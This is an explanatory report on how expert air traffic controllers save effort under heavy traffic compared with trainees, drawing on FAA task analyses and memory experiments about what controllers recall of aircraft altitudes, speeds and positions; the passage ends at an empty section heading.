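# How expert and novice air traffic controllers differ in saving effort under heavy traffic

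## What does a controller do, and what does economizing mean?

Air traffic controllers keep aircraft a safe distance apart and keep traffic moving. They follow each flight on a display, talk to its pilots by radio, and tell them when to turn, climb, descend or change speed. Tower controllers handle aircraft on and around the runways. En route controllers handle aircraft between airports, usually by radar, from a control room that may be hundreds of miles from the traffic.

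A controller cannot stop the traffic to catch up. When more aircraft arrive, the controller has to give each one less attention or fall behind. Experienced controllers seem to reduce their attention to each aircraft more safely than trainees do, and psychologists have been trying to find out how for about half a century.

### One aircraft through a sector

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control in the United States, divides en route airspace into blocks called sectors. One controller or a small team is responsible for each sector. Other countries work in much the same way, though their rules and equipment differ in detail.

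An airliner cruising east at 35,000 feet appears on the controller's radar display as a small symbol beside a data block, a few lines of text that give its call sign, altitude and speed. The display is a flat map that shows height only as a number, so the controller has to picture the third dimension. Other details, such as the aircraft's type and planned route, come from a flight progress strip. This is traditionally a narrow slip of paper for each flight, on which the controller writes every change, but many control rooms now use an electronic list instead. Together these items make up the flight data.

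Before the airliner reaches the sector, the neighboring sector's controller offers a handoff, the transfer of an aircraft from one sector's controller to the next. The FAA's *Transfer of Radar Identification*, part of its rules for controllers, normally requires the sending controller to complete the handoff before the aircraft crosses the boundary. The receiving controller first checks that the data block matches the symbol and imposes any restrictions needed for the aircraft to enter safely. With automated equipment, the two controllers may not need to speak. The pilot then changes radio frequency and checks in.

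The controller now looks for conflicts, which are predicted losses of separation. Separation is the minimum horizontal or vertical distance required between two aircraft. The FAA's *Radar Separation* sets the usual en route horizontal distance at 5 nautical miles, a little over 9 kilometres. The FAA's *Altitude Assignment and Verification* gives the usual height difference as 1,000 feet. Aircraft need only one of the two, so they may pass directly over each other if the height between them is sufficient. Wickens and Dehais (2019), in *Expertise in Aviation*, compare the protected zone around each aircraft to a hockey puck because it is wide and flat.

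There are many exceptions. Controllers can keep aircraft 3 miles apart in some designated areas up to about 23,000 feet, where surveillance is good enough, but must keep them 10 miles apart at 60,000 feet and above. Small aircraft need extra room behind very large ones, which leave turbulent air in their wake. Above 41,000 feet, the vertical minimum doubles to 2,000 feet. For any aircraft not approved for the closer spacing, it doubles from 29,000 feet upward.

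Rules about cruising altitude make some of the checking easy. Up to 41,000 feet, aircraft on easterly courses normally cruise at odd thousands of feet and those on westerly courses at even thousands. Our airliner at 35,000 feet will therefore pass well above or below most of the level traffic coming the other way. The harder cases are aircraft on a converging course at the same altitude, and aircraft climbing or descending through that altitude.

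If the controller finds a conflict, they instruct a pilot to change heading, altitude or speed. The pilot reads the instruction back, and the controller listens for mistakes and enters the change. *Air Traffic Controller Working Memory* (Stein and Garland, 1993), an FAA report on the memory demands of the job, describes an example. The controller notices that two airliners may conflict and puts their strips side by side as a reminder. The controller tells one crew to climb to 32,000 feet, crosses out 300 on the strip and writes 320. Meanwhile, the other crew reports reaching 30,000 feet, which the controller also has to note. Each act is small, but the controller is listening, writing and deciding more or less at once.

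After giving an instruction, a controller also has to check later that the aircraft did what its pilot agreed to do. This relies on what psychologists call prospective memory, which is remembering to do something at a future moment. Every unfinished climb or temporary heading is another thing to remember.

At the far side of the sector, the controller hands the aircraft off to the next controller. The first controller must resolve any remaining conflict before sending the pilot to the next frequency, and must pass on headings or speed limits that the next controller cannot see in the flight data. Once the handoff has begun, the first controller needs the next controller's approval to change the aircraft's path, altitude or speed. An early handoff therefore completes one task sooner but leaves the first controller less free to make changes later.

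Two people often share this work. The FAA's *En Route Operations and Services* describes the basic sector as one radar position and one radar associate position. The radar controller talks to the aircraft. The associate, or "D-side", calls other sectors, looks after the strips or electronic flight data, and helps to plan. The division is loose, however. The FAA's *Team Position Responsibilities* makes the whole team responsible for the sector and notes that the tasks stay the same whether one, two or three people do them. The number of aircraft in a sector is therefore a poor measure of one person's load unless we also know how many people shared the work.

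### The same two jets in light and heavy traffic

Economizing means reducing the attention, memory and action that a controller devotes to each aircraft while still keeping aircraft separated. A controller who stops checking for conflicts also saves effort, but this doesn't count as economizing because the controller is no longer ensuring separation.

Suppose a second jet, flying north-east, is also at 35,000 feet and will cross our airliner's path in ten minutes, with only three miles between them. In a quiet sector, the controller can wait a little to see whether the gap widens by itself. If it doesn't, the controller can turn one jet a few degrees so that it passes behind the other, watch the pair until they are clear, and then turn the jet back on course. The airline loses almost nothing, but the controller has to keep coming back to the problem.

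If the same two jets are in a sector with fifteen others, the controller checks that the levels down to 33,000 feet are free, sends one jet down at once, confirms that it has levelled off, and stops thinking about the pair. Controllers say that each jet is now "not a factor" for the other. The descent may have been unnecessary, and the jet will probably burn more fuel at the lower level, but nobody needs to watch that crossing for several minutes. A choice made to reduce the controller's own work is a workload management strategy. It can involve acting sooner and more firmly than the traffic requires, because an instruction that takes ten seconds may remove the need for a dozen glances.

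*Regulation of Working Methods as a Function of Work-Load* (Sperandio, 1978) is the classic account of this behaviour and draws on Sperandio's studies of controllers in the 1970s. He found that as demand rose, controllers increasingly used procedures that took less effort, and relaxed some of the quality standards they had set for themselves. This change of method worked as a feedback loop that delayed overload and kept it from setting in abruptly.

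Controllers can also save effort without changing how they handle each aircraft. The US National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997) reports that busy controllers apply stricter criteria to pilots' requests, drop low-priority tasks, and pass work to pilots or less busy colleagues. Some of these steps eliminate work, while others shift it to someone else. When a controller refuses a shortcut to save effort, the pilot flies a longer route.

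The loop that Sperandio described also complicates measurement. The National Research Council assumes that controllers try to hold their mental effort fairly constant by changing strategy as demand changes. If so, a controller who switches to less demanding methods as traffic grows may report much the same effort with twelve aircraft as with eight. Traffic can then grow for some time with little outward sign of strain, until the controller has no easier method left. If it keeps growing, the controller reaches saturation, the point at which they can no longer keep up with the work that traffic demands. One controller may be much closer to saturation than another who handles the same traffic, even if neither makes errors.

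How demanding the traffic is depends on more than the number of aircraft. The same study lists four properties of events that matter: how often they occur, how complex they are, whether the controller expected them, and whether they are familiar. Advance warning helps even with a hard problem. For example, a controller who can see that pilots will soon ask to go around a storm can do some of the planning before the first request.

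### Situation awareness and chunking

To decide which aircraft can safely receive less attention, a controller has to know what is going on in the sector. Psychologists call this knowledge situation awareness, and controllers call it "the picture". The standard definition, from the psychologist Mica Endsley, has three levels. At the lowest level, the controller notices a change, for example that an aircraft has begun to descend. At the next, the controller understands that the descent will take it through another aircraft's altitude. At the highest, the controller predicts that the two will be too close in about four minutes. Wickens and Dehais connect noticing mainly with visual scanning and understanding with prior knowledge. Prediction also needs prior knowledge, and it depends heavily on working memory, the small store in which people hold and manipulate what they are currently thinking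 about.

Working memory is a severe constraint in this job. Stein and Garland estimate that controllers keep most information ready for use for three to five minutes, then discard it. Meanwhile, new calls and new aircraft take up the same limited memory. Remembering the call sign, altitude, speed, heading and route of fifteen aircraft would mean holding seventy-five items, all liable to change.

People can work around the limit by chunking, which means remembering several items as one group. An experienced chess player, for example, sees a familiar formation where a beginner sees six separate pieces. In air traffic control, a chunk might be "the three arrivals in line for the same airport" or "the two that cross at the beacon". The National Research Council, citing an FAA-commissioned task analysis from 1993, suggests that experienced controllers may recognize an event involving several aircraft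 without working through them one at a time. Chunking also reduces the work of checking. If the controller knows that three arrivals are in line and flying at the same speed, one look at the spacing covers all three.

Long practice also changes the kind of thinking a problem requires. The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen distinguished rule-based behaviour, in which a person recognizes a situation and applies a known response, from knowledge-based behaviour, in which the person has to reason out an answer. Knowledge-based behaviour is slower and takes far more effort. A complex traffic situation that a trainee has to reason through may be routine for a controller who has seen it many times, so the same display can create different workloads for the two of them.

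This efficiency carries a risk. Controllers, like other people, are quick to perceive what they expect and poor at perceiving what they don't. When they take their attention off an aircraft, they are assuming, perhaps wrongly, that it will keep doing what it should.

### How researchers study the skill

An observer can see very little of this. A controller who has just dismissed ten aircraft as harmless looks the same as one who has overlooked them. Researchers have therefore borrowed or devised several methods of studying how controllers think, each of which misses something.

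Cognitive task analysis is a set of methods, usually centred on interviews, for finding out what skilled people notice, know and decide while they work. *Integrated Task and Job Analysis of Air Traffic Controllers* (1998), a European report, combined direct observation of controllers at work with a "cognitive interview" about how they process information in particular tasks. A follow-up, *Traffic Controller Tasks and Cognitive Processes in the ECAC Area* (2000), applied the method in fifteen control units and compared en route work with airport and approach work. Interviews can bring out reasons that no instrument records, but practised skills are often hard to put into words, and people asked for a reason tend to give one whether or not it guided them.

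Replaying a simulation gives the interview a firmer basis. The controller handles simulated traffic while the researchers record it, then watches the recording and describes what he or she was thinking at each point. Commenting afterwards does not disturb the work as talking aloud during it would, but hindsight can make the account neater than the original thinking.

Researchers usually test a controller's memory by stopping a simulation, blanking the display and asking the controller to place the aircraft on an empty map or give their altitudes and call signs. A controller who cannot report an aircraft's speed may have lost track of the aircraft, or may have saved effort by not memorizing a number that was always there to look up. Only the traffic situation can show which explanation is right.

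Eye tracking uses cameras to record where a person looks and for how long, and it does not depend on memory or self-report. It can show that a controller returned to one pair of aircraft nine times and to another only once, but not what the controller understood about either pair, since people sometimes look straight at something without taking it in.

### Who counts as an expert?

All these methods are used to compare experts with novices, so the quality of the comparison depends on how well participants are sorted into the two groups. In this report, an expert is a fully qualified controller, usually with years of experience, and a novice or trainee is someone still training to qualify. Studies define these groups differently, however, and some use students who have never trained as controllers.

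Wickens and Dehais separate two meanings of expertise in aviation. One is experience, which researchers can measure from a logbook or a licence. The other is proficiency, or how well a person performs. The two often go together, but experience does not guarantee high proficiency, and accident reports document many errors by pilots with long careers. Decision making is especially hard to learn from experience alone, because poor decisions often turn out well. A controller who acts too late on a conflict but still avoids an incident may learn nothing, or may wrongly conclude that there was time to spare.

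Qualification is also an imperfect measure of expertise, because much of a controller's skill is tied to a particular place. Controllers know their sector's routes, the spots where conflicts tend to form and the habits of neighbouring sectors. According to the National Research Council, an event that a controller would handle by rule in a familiar sector can require fresh problem solving in a new one. The FAA's training system reflects this. *The Air Traffic Controller Workforce Plan 2026* counts about 11,000 certified controllers in April 2026 and another 4,000 in training, of whom roughly 1,000 had already qualified elsewhere and were retraining at a new facility. Many of these 1,000 trainees would be experts if judged by years served.

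Researchers who test experts in their home sector cannot easily tell general skill from local knowledge. Using an invented sector removes the advantage of local knowledge, but it may also remove much of the experts' expertise.

Selection also complicates the comparison. The National Academies' *The Air Traffic Controller Workforce Imperative* (2025) estimates that full certification takes roughly two to five years from the start of training, depending on the facility and the person. It projects that 65 to 75 percent of recruits will be certified, but also cites FAA estimates closer to half. Qualified controllers are therefore those who remained after others failed or resigned. When they outperform trainees, some of the gap may have existed on the first day of training, and a study that tests each group once cannot separate that part from what the experts learned on the job.

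## What did the task analyses find experts doing differently?

Between 1990 and 1992, Redding, Ryder, Seamster, Purcell and Cannon carried out a cognitive task analysis of en route control for the FAA. The agency used the findings to decide what to teach, and in what order, for a new training curriculum. The National Research Council also drew on this work when it suggested that experienced controllers recognize some events as a whole.

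*Cognitive Task Analysis of Prioritization in Air Traffic Control* (1992), the team's account of its first phase, describes four groups of participants from all 20 en route centers in the continental United States. The lowest group was "developmental" controllers, the FAA's term for trainees, who had not yet had formal radar training, and the highest was experts who were supervisors. Because the novices were already training to be controllers, the comparison is more useful than one with university students. But supervisors are unusual among experts because they spend part of their time watching other controllers and judging their work, which may make them better than their colleagues at explaining what a controller should do.

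The team used seven methods. Three were interviews: open conversations, structured questions, and accounts of critical incidents. Controllers also solved problems in pairs and took a test of cognitive style, the way a person habitually takes in and organizes information. The other two methods used the Dynamic Simulator (DYSIM), on which controllers handled made-up traffic.

From all this the team drew up a list of 12 primary tasks (later 13) and a hierarchy of experts' goals, with the methods they use to reach them. It also described the experts' mental model, or how they organize what they know about the airspace and its traffic. It sorted controllers' strategies into planning ahead, monitoring what the traffic is doing, and managing workload.

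### Fewer strategies, but more kinds

For the main comparison, experts, intermediates and novices each worked two 20-minute problems at 65 percent complexity, then commented on a replay. The team coded the strategies in these commentaries. For example, a remark that a jet was well above everything else and could be left alone would count as one use of "identify aircraft that are not a factor".

| | Experts | Intermediates | Novices |
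|---|---|---|---|
| Total strategies, as given in the text | 114 | 136 | 162 |
| Total strategies, adding up the study's tables | about 210 | about 252 | about 272 |
| Different kinds of strategy, first problem | 27 | 23 | 22 |
| "Identify aircraft that are not a factor" | 12 | 5 | 2 |

The experts used the fewest strategies in total but the widest variety. The totals in the paper's text and tables disagree, and no single correction reconciles them. The tables' totals are about 1.85 times the text's for experts and intermediates, but only about 1.7 times for novices. The groups rank in the same order either way, but experts used 30 percent fewer strategies than novices by the text's totals and 23 percent fewer by the tables', so the direction of the difference is more certain than its size.

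The experts' greater variety is surprising because the novices mentioned more strategies overall, which gave them more chances to mention a rare one. But the gap is only four or five kinds, and a single remark by one controller is enough to add a kind to a group's list. The counts are also for whole groups, so the experts' higher number could mean that each expert had a large repertoire, or that each had a modest one and the experts differed more from one another than the novices did.

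The clearest evidence that experts economize comes from the workload management strategies they described, which are ways of sparing themselves work. Experts averaged 2.20 of these and intermediates 0.90, even though experts described fewer strategies overall.

The "not a factor" counts support the same conclusion and rise steadily from novice to expert, but they are very small. If the groups were the same size and every remark were independent, chance would produce a split as uneven as 12 to 2 about once in eighty tries, and one as uneven as 12 to 5 about once in seven. The real evidence is weaker than that because remarks by the same person are not independent, and one controller who liked the phrase could account for several of the twelve.

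A novice may also ignore a harmless aircraft without having learned to announce that it is "not a factor", which would leave nothing to code in the replay commentary. But a novice who never decided whether the aircraft mattered might say nothing either, and the counts cannot distinguish the two cases.

### From aircraft to traffic events

Setting an aircraft aside early saves work because the controller no longer has to consider its possible conflicts with every other aircraft. A conflict involves two aircraft, so the number of possible conflicts grows faster than the number of aircraft. A sector with *n* aircraft has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Twelve aircraft make 66 pairs, but if the controller can rule out five of the aircraft, the remaining seven make only 21. Controllers don't check every pair one by one, but they still have less to consider when there are fewer possible conflicts.

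Experts reduce the problem further by grouping the remaining aircraft into traffic events. An event is a set of aircraft that the controller has to handle together because they are about to interact. The seven aircraft might make up three events: three arrivals in line for the same airport, two jets whose paths cross, and a departure climbing through the altitude of another flight. If the events do not interfere with each other, the controller has four relationships to watch instead of 21: two gaps in the line of arrivals, one crossing and one climb.

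Aircraft belong to the same event if their paths will bring them together, even if they are far apart on the display now. Two jets 80 miles apart are part of one event if they will reach the same point at the same time and altitude. Two others whose symbols almost touch may be unrelated because one is 6,000 feet higher. A trainee who groups aircraft by their position on the display will tend to watch the second pair and miss the first.

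An event also gives the controller a task and a deadline. The controller has to make a decision about the crossing before the jets get too close, while the arrivals may need almost nothing for several minutes. The controller can then put three jobs in order, which is much easier than ranking seven aircraft. Once the controller has resolved the crossing, neither aircraft may need further attention.

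They drop out only while the assumptions hold, and grouping saves effort as long as the controller notices when the groups have changed. A jet that was not a factor at 35,000 feet may become one when its pilot asks to descend out of turbulence, and a turn to avoid one aircraft can put a flight in the way of another. Some aircraft also belong to two events at once. If the second arrival has to descend through the altitude of the crossing jets, slowing it to keep its distance behind the first arrival may disrupt the timing of the crossing.

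### Experts with too much traffic

The two comparison problems were not heavy traffic for a qualified controller, because a 65 percent workload leaves plenty of spare capacity if 100 percent means a full load. The team therefore gave experts another problem at about 125 percent workload and again recorded their commentary over the replay.

About 22 percent of the strategies in this problem were for managing workload. Even when traffic exceeded a full load, most of what the experts described was still ordinary planning and monitoring.

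One typical strategy of this kind is to choose the action that needs the least monitoring, such as an early change of altitude for one of two crossing jets. Controllers have several other ways to get through an overfull period:

- They can clear a departing aircraft to its final altitude in one instruction, once the way is free, instead of taking it up in steps that each need a call and a reply.
- They can send an aircraft to the next sector's frequency as soon as it is clear of other traffic, so that its pilot's calls go to somebody else.
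- They can ask a neighboring sector to slow or hold aircraft before they arrive.
- They can leave calls to other sectors to the radar associate and keep their own attention on the display and the radio.

These tactics have different drawbacks. A single climb instruction takes almost no effort if the controller has checked the altitudes properly, but the controller is then relying on that check being right. Holding aircraft outside the boundary delays passengers and adds to a neighboring controller's work. An associate can take over calls only if one is on duty, and the radar controller still has to explain what is wanted. Some of the savings therefore depend on skill, and others on who else is on duty and how busy they are. A controller may also have to act before the sector is full, since arranging a hold or briefing a colleague takes time.

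The study showed that experts used more workload management than intermediates in moderate traffic and relied on it in very heavy traffic. But only experts worked the overload problem, so the study could not compare them with trainees under the heavier load. Trainees might have fallen further behind, and they might also have discovered some of the same tactics once they had no choice.

The moderate problems were probably harder for trainees, who have to reason out steps that are routine for an expert. The "not a factor" counts suggest that controllers have to learn how to save effort. If being busy were enough, the least experienced group should have saved the most effort, but the counts show the opposite.

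### Did the strategies prevent errors?

Using fewer strategies is not an improvement if the controller makes more mistakes, so the team compared how often each person used each type of strategy with how many errors that person made. People who used monitoring strategies more often tended to make fewer errors, with a correlation of −0.91, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. The correlation for "not a factor" was −0.80, which was not statistically significant.

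Both correlations come from five people. With so few, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.88, in either direction, to pass the usual test of significance. The standard confidence interval for the monitoring result runs from −0.99 to −0.14, so the true correlation could be very weak. The interval for "not a factor" runs from −0.99 to about +0.28, so dismissing more aircraft could even go with slightly more errors. A single unusual controller could create or remove either result. If the team tested many types of strategy against the error counts, one or two would probably have passed by luck.

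Even a solid correlation would not show whether more monitoring reduces errors or errors reduce monitoring. Controllers who monitor more may catch problems before they turn into errors. But a controller who has made an error has to spend the next few minutes repairing it, which leaves less time to monitor anything else.

The correlation suggests that the controllers who made the fewest errors checked the traffic more, or at least talked more about checking it. If this result holds up, saving effort may not mean checking less. Controllers could set aside harmless aircraft and spend the time on the ones that could still conflict. However, five commentaries are too few to establish this, and a count of monitoring strategies does not show which aircraft the controller was monitoring.

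### How far to trust the counts

Besides the number of participants, the choice of transcripts was a weakness. The team coded only the five best of seven complete transcripts. This is understandable, since a muddled or nearly silent commentary is hard to code, but it favors people who are good at describing their own thinking, and they are not necessarily the best controllers. Dropping two of the seven transcripts could easily change averages as small as 2.20 and 0.90.

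Spoken commentary poses a more serious problem for the claim that experts do less, because people find it hard to report skills that practice has made automatic. The experts' low total could mean that they used fewer strategies, as the team's count suggests, or that they used just as many but no longer noticed some of them.

This is less of a problem for the workload management results. If automatic skill made the experts say less about everything, it should also have lowered their counts for saving effort and dismissing aircraft, but those counts were higher than the novices'. The true difference would disappear only if the team had missed even more of the novices' strategies than of the experts'. That could have happened if the novices lacked the phrases the coders were looking for, but automatic skill alone would not be expected to cause it.

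The airspace was also unfamiliar to the participants, so the experts could not use local knowledge. They may therefore save more effort in their own sectors than they did in the simulator.

The study reasonably supports the claim that experts more often choose actions that save them work and more often decide explicitly that an aircraft does not matter. The evidence that they use fewer strategies overall is weaker, because both the totals and the counting method are open to doubt. The evidence that either habit prevents errors is only suggestive.

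### The FAA's newer task models

More than thirty years later, the FAA commissioned another cognitive task analysis of its en route centers, this time from the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit research organization. Hall, Grigg and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Task Analyses of Air Traffic Management (ATM) Workforce*, set out to cover all the work at each position. Other recent analyses had mostly looked at the tasks that a particular computer system affected.

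The MITRE team's own air traffic specialists first helped its engineers draft the models. To correct the draft, the team spent about 60 hours at the Seattle, Oakland and Miami centers, observing operations and holding guided discussions with controllers, supervisors and managers. It chose these centers for the variety of their work. All three, for instance, have airspace without radar coverage and sectors at very high altitude, but only Oakland has the oceanic positions the team wanted to study.

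The result covers 633 tasks: 368 for the radar controller and radar associate, 134 for oceanic controllers, 77 for operations supervisors, and 54 for the staff who manage the flow of traffic through the whole center. The earlier study listed only 12 or 13 primary tasks because it divided the work into larger pieces. Hall and colleagues wanted enough detail for a computer to simulate the job.

Each model has two layers. The first is a flowchart of the steps in an activity, such as accepting a handoff. The second describes the decisions in steps that require thought, such as evaluating that handoff. The team based the second layer on GOMS, a method from research on human–computer interaction that breaks a skill into goals, operators, methods and selection rules. Operators are elementary acts, such as reading an altitude or pressing a key. A method is a sequence of operators that achieves a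 goal, and a selection rule specifies which method a person will use when more than one would work.

This is a convenient way to describe economizing. An expert and a trainee may share the goal of keeping two jets apart, and both may know how to turn an aircraft or change its altitude, but they differ in the selection rule. The trainee might always turn one of the jets, while the expert turns it in light traffic and changes its altitude in heavy traffic. A list of their tasks would look identical, so it would not show the difference that the Redding team was trying to count.

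Hall and colleagues did not make that comparison, however. They modeled how controllers work at each position and did not sort them by skill. They also left out on-the-job training and mainly administrative tasks to concentrate on frequent tasks that directly affect operations. Their models therefore describe a competent controller but do not show how a trainee falls short of one. A trainee who follows the same flowchart may take longer over a step, forget it, or do it at the wrong time.

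In the models, judging workload is a separate mental step, called "Evaluate Position Workload", within the activity "Manage Position Workload". All three centers also manage workload by combining sectors and splitting them again, which no controller can do alone. Splitting a sector can relieve a controller who has run out of ways to save effort, but it takes a second team, and the first controller has to explain the traffic to them at a busy moment.

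MITRE's next step is to put the flowcharts into a simulation program called IMPRINT so that the FAA can look for points where the mental demands on a controller become too great. Such a simulation could run the same traffic under two rules, one that always turns aircraft and one that switches to altitude changes as the load rises, to compare the work each creates. It would still need times and error rates from real controllers of different skill levels. Hall and colleagues recommend checking the models at more centers and extending them to airport towers and approach control.

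## What do controllers remember about their aircraft, and does experience change it?

If experts set harmless aircraft aside, they should remember less about those aircraft afterwards. Memory tests can check this without relying on controllers to describe their own thinking, which was the weakness of the replay commentaries.

### A nearly full map with few details

An early test of controllers' memory appears in *ATC Training Analysis Study* (1988), which Means, Mumaw, Roth and colleagues carried out for the FAA. Three expert controllers handled simulated traffic for 30 to 45 minutes, then marked on a paper map every aircraft they could remember. Gronlund, Dougherty and colleagues (1997) report in *The Role of Memory in Air Traffic Control* that the three controllers recalled about 90 percent of the aircraft and placed about 95 percent within 10 nautical miles of their true positions. When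 given the call signs and asked for other flight data, they recalled only 28 percent of the aircraft types and 6 percent of the speeds.

Ten miles is twice the usual en route separation, so no controller could keep aircraft apart with such a map alone. But it is accurate enough for a controller to know where to look, and to get the rest from the display and flight strips.

The controllers also recalled twice as much flight data about "hot" aircraft, the ones they had controlled heavily, as about "cold" ones. Means and colleagues suggested that memory might depend on how many instructions a controller had given an aircraft, or on what kind. For instance, controllers who had steered an aircraft by giving it headings remembered its route better.

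The controllers chose which aircraft to instruct, and they gave more instructions to an aircraft heading for a conflict than to one cruising alone. Such an aircraft also matters more, so either the instructions or its importance could explain why controllers remember it.

### Does handling an aircraft make it memorable?

To separate the two, Gronlund and colleagues scripted the pilots' requests. Eighteen fully qualified en route controllers who taught at the FAA Academy took part. Each worked two half-hour scenarios in an invented sector they already knew, with about 13 aircraft on the display at a time. Some simulated pilots asked for three altitude changes and some for one. Others called three times or once without needing any change, for example to report turbulence.

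Controllers gave the correct altitude for 66 percent of the aircraft whose altitude they had changed three times, 72 percent of those whose altitude they had changed once, and 83 percent of those that had only called, whether the pilot had called once or three times. These differences were not statistically significant, but the trend was the opposite of what the "hot aircraft" explanation predicts, which is that controllers know most about the aircraft they have handled most.

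Controllers mistakenly gave an aircraft's earlier altitude only once. The psychologist V. D. Hopkin argued in 1980 that forgetting may be as vital a skill for controllers as remembering, because an out-of-date altitude can interfere with the current one. These controllers seem to have forgotten old altitudes even when they failed to retain the new one.

The purpose of an instruction may affect recall more than the number of instructions does. Recall was 100 percent when altitude was the reason for a conflict and the controller had changed it three times, against 66 percent for aircraft with three changes and no conflict. That comparison seems to rest on only eight controllers, so it needs follow-up before anyone relies on it.

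Controllers also remembered altitude better than other data. They answered 71 percent of altitude questions correctly overall (though the scores for the separate conditions average nearer 77), compared with 42 percent of other questions. They said they remembered the answer to 94 percent of altitude questions but only 44 percent of speed questions. For the remaining speed questions, they guessed or relied on general knowledge, such as how fast that kind of aircraft usually flies. Across all questions, they were right in 66 percent of the answers they said they remembered, but in only 27 percent of those they based on general knowledge.

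In a second experiment, Gronlund and colleagues tested whether an aircraft's role in the traffic affected how well controllers remembered it. Fourteen controllers, six of whom had also taken part in the first experiment, worked ten short scenarios in which they had to put arriving aircraft in order. The researchers then asked them about three kinds of aircraft pairs: the pair the controller was actively separating, a pair that might conflict soon, and a pair that was close together but in no danger of conflict.

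Altitude recall was almost the same for all three, at 69, 67 and 66 percent. Recall of exact speed was low throughout, but better for the pair in conflict (29 percent) than for the harmless pair (19 percent). The controllers usually came within 20 knots of the right speed, and they often knew which of two aircraft was faster. That may be all they needed, since a controller can tell a pilot to slow by 10 knots without knowing the exact speed.

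Handling an aircraft made it somewhat more familiar to controllers. They recognized the call signs of the conflicting pair more reliably than those of the other aircraft, although they knew the pair's altitudes no better.

The second experiment was flawed, however, because some of the "harmless" aircraft had been in conflict earlier in the scenario. Controllers might reasonably have kept treating them as important, which would have hidden any difference.

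### Sorting aircraft by importance

The next experiment removed that flaw by including aircraft that never came into conflict with anything. Gronlund, Ohrt and colleagues (1998), in *Aircraft Importance and Its Relevance to Situation Awareness*, tested 11 controllers who had been fully qualified for an average of 14 years. They too were Academy instructors, and on average they had last worked live traffic four years earlier. Each worked alone through two half-hour scenarios, with about 15 aircraft on the display whenever the researchers stopped the traffic. The questions concerned four kinds of pair:

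| Condition | What the two aircraft were doing | Time to loss of separation | Recall of exact altitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic-level | Converging at the same altitude | About 2 minutes | Better |
| Traffic-climb | One climbing through the other's altitude | About 2 minutes | 72.2% for the level aircraft, 18.3% for the climbing one |
| Pre-traffic | Flying paths that would bring them together later | About 10 minutes | Better |
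| Never-traffic | Staying clear of each other and of all other aircraft | None | Worse |

The controllers placed 79.6 percent of all aircraft on the map, with an average error of about 9.6 nautical miles. They remembered the positions of harmless aircraft about as well as those of aircraft in conflict. Across all conditions, they gave the exact altitude 56.5 percent of the time and the exact speed 20.6 percent. An aircraft's importance made no difference to how well they remembered its speed, and their answers were seldom much better than guesses. An air traffic specialist advising the team estimated that a guess at speed would be right about one time in ten.

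By contrast, controllers remembered altitude better for aircraft that might conflict than for those that never would, except for the climbing aircraft. They did no better when the conflict was two minutes away than when it was ten minutes away. Gronlund and colleagues concluded that importance has only two levels, depending on whether an aircraft might conflict with another.

From this they inferred that controllers keep track of every aircraft's position, even those of harmless aircraft, because a controller cannot tell whether an aircraft is in another's way without knowing where it is. In this account, controllers use the positions to sort aircraft into important and unimportant ones, then concentrate on remembering the altitudes of the important ones. This would explain why importance affected memory for altitude but not for position.

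This account is plausible, but controllers cannot sort aircraft by position on a flat map alone. Two jets whose paths cross are harmless if one is 4,000 feet higher, and the controller has to read both altitudes to know that. Perhaps controllers read a harmless aircraft's altitude, see that it doesn't matter and then forget it. The experiment could not distinguish this from never taking in the altitude, because it measured only what controllers remembered when the traffic stopped.

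The two studies also disagree about memory for altitude, since the 1997 experiment found that an aircraft's importance had no effect on it. The later study deserves more weight on this point because its harmless aircraft stayed harmless throughout, but it had fewer participants. Gronlund and colleagues claimed only initial support for the idea. They also noted that they had not measured moment-to-moment performance, so they could not say whether concentrating on important aircraft was the best strategy.

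In the later study's scenarios, controllers seem to have remembered the exact altitudes and little more. In 1997 the team had suggested that controllers might save effort by remembering only the gist, for example that one jet is higher than the other, and forgetting the numbers. In 1998 they asked both kinds of question. Controllers gave the exact altitude correctly 56.5 percent of the time. They did hardly better when asked whether one aircraft was higher, lower or level with another, answering correctly 57.9 percent of the time, although a guess would be right one time in three. A controller who knew each altitude 56.5 percent of the time, and guessed whenever either one was missing, would get about 55 percent of the comparisons right, almost as many as the controllers did.

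Controllers also remembered altitudes better when most aircraft followed standard routes, giving the exact altitude 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent when most flew straight to their destinations. Conflicts on standard routes tend to arise at known crossings, so a controller can concentrate on a few places. When aircraft fly direct, conflicts can arise anywhere, and looking for them may leave less attention for altitudes. But the team used just one scenario of each type, and the two may have differed in other ways that affected memory.

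### Climbing aircraft

The low score for climbing aircraft is a problem for the idea that controllers remember what matters. An aircraft climbing through another's altitude two minutes before a loss of separation is highly important. Yet controllers gave the assigned altitude, where the aircraft was supposed to level off, for only 18.3 percent of the climbing aircraft, compared with 72.2 percent of the level aircraft in the same conflicts.

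The controllers did not seem to know that their memory was poor. The researchers had asked them for a lower and an upper limit between which they were 95 percent certain that the altitude lay. The true altitude fell within those limits for only 45.4 percent of the climbing aircraft and 80.4 percent of the level ones, so the controllers were overconfident about both, but far more so about the climbing aircraft. They knew the climbing aircraft less well and should have given wider ranges for them, but their ranges averaged 1,303 feet for climbing aircraft and 3,280 feet for level ones.

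Gronlund and colleagues had asked for the assigned altitude, but some controllers may have tried to estimate the aircraft's current altitude instead. The team therefore rescored the answers, accepting either the assigned altitude or anything within 2,000 feet of the current one. The score rose only to 30.3 percent, so confusion about the question can explain only a small part of the gap.

Another possible explanation was timing, because the climbing aircraft had typically entered the sector and begun to climb shortly before the simulation stopped. The team thought this unlikely because the Pre-traffic aircraft had also entered late, and controllers remembered their altitudes well. That comparison addresses the late entry but not the recent climb. A controller who approved a climb moments before the stop had little time to learn the new altitude, whereas the displayed altitude of an aircraft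 in level flight stays the same. The order of the questions is a less likely cause, because the researchers always asked about the climbing aircraft and its level partner at the same stage.

Controllers may also have remembered the conflict but not the altitude. Knowing that one jet is climbing through the other's level might be enough to deal with the conflict. Gronlund and colleagues could not test this for climbing aircraft alone, because every "higher or lower" question involved both aircraft in a pair. But a controller who relied on this kind of memory would have had good reason to give a wide range of altitudes, and these controllers gave a narrow one.

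If the weakness is real, it could be dangerous. In 1993, 83 percent of en route operational errors in the United States, when controllers allowed aircraft to get too close, involved an aircraft that was changing altitude. But the rules already keep most level aircraft at different heights, so many conflicts would probably involve climbs and descents even if controllers remembered every altitude perfectly. The percentage shows that a memory lapse would do the most harm when an aircraft is changing altitude, but it doesn't show how many of the errors such lapses caused.

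### What three retired controllers recalled

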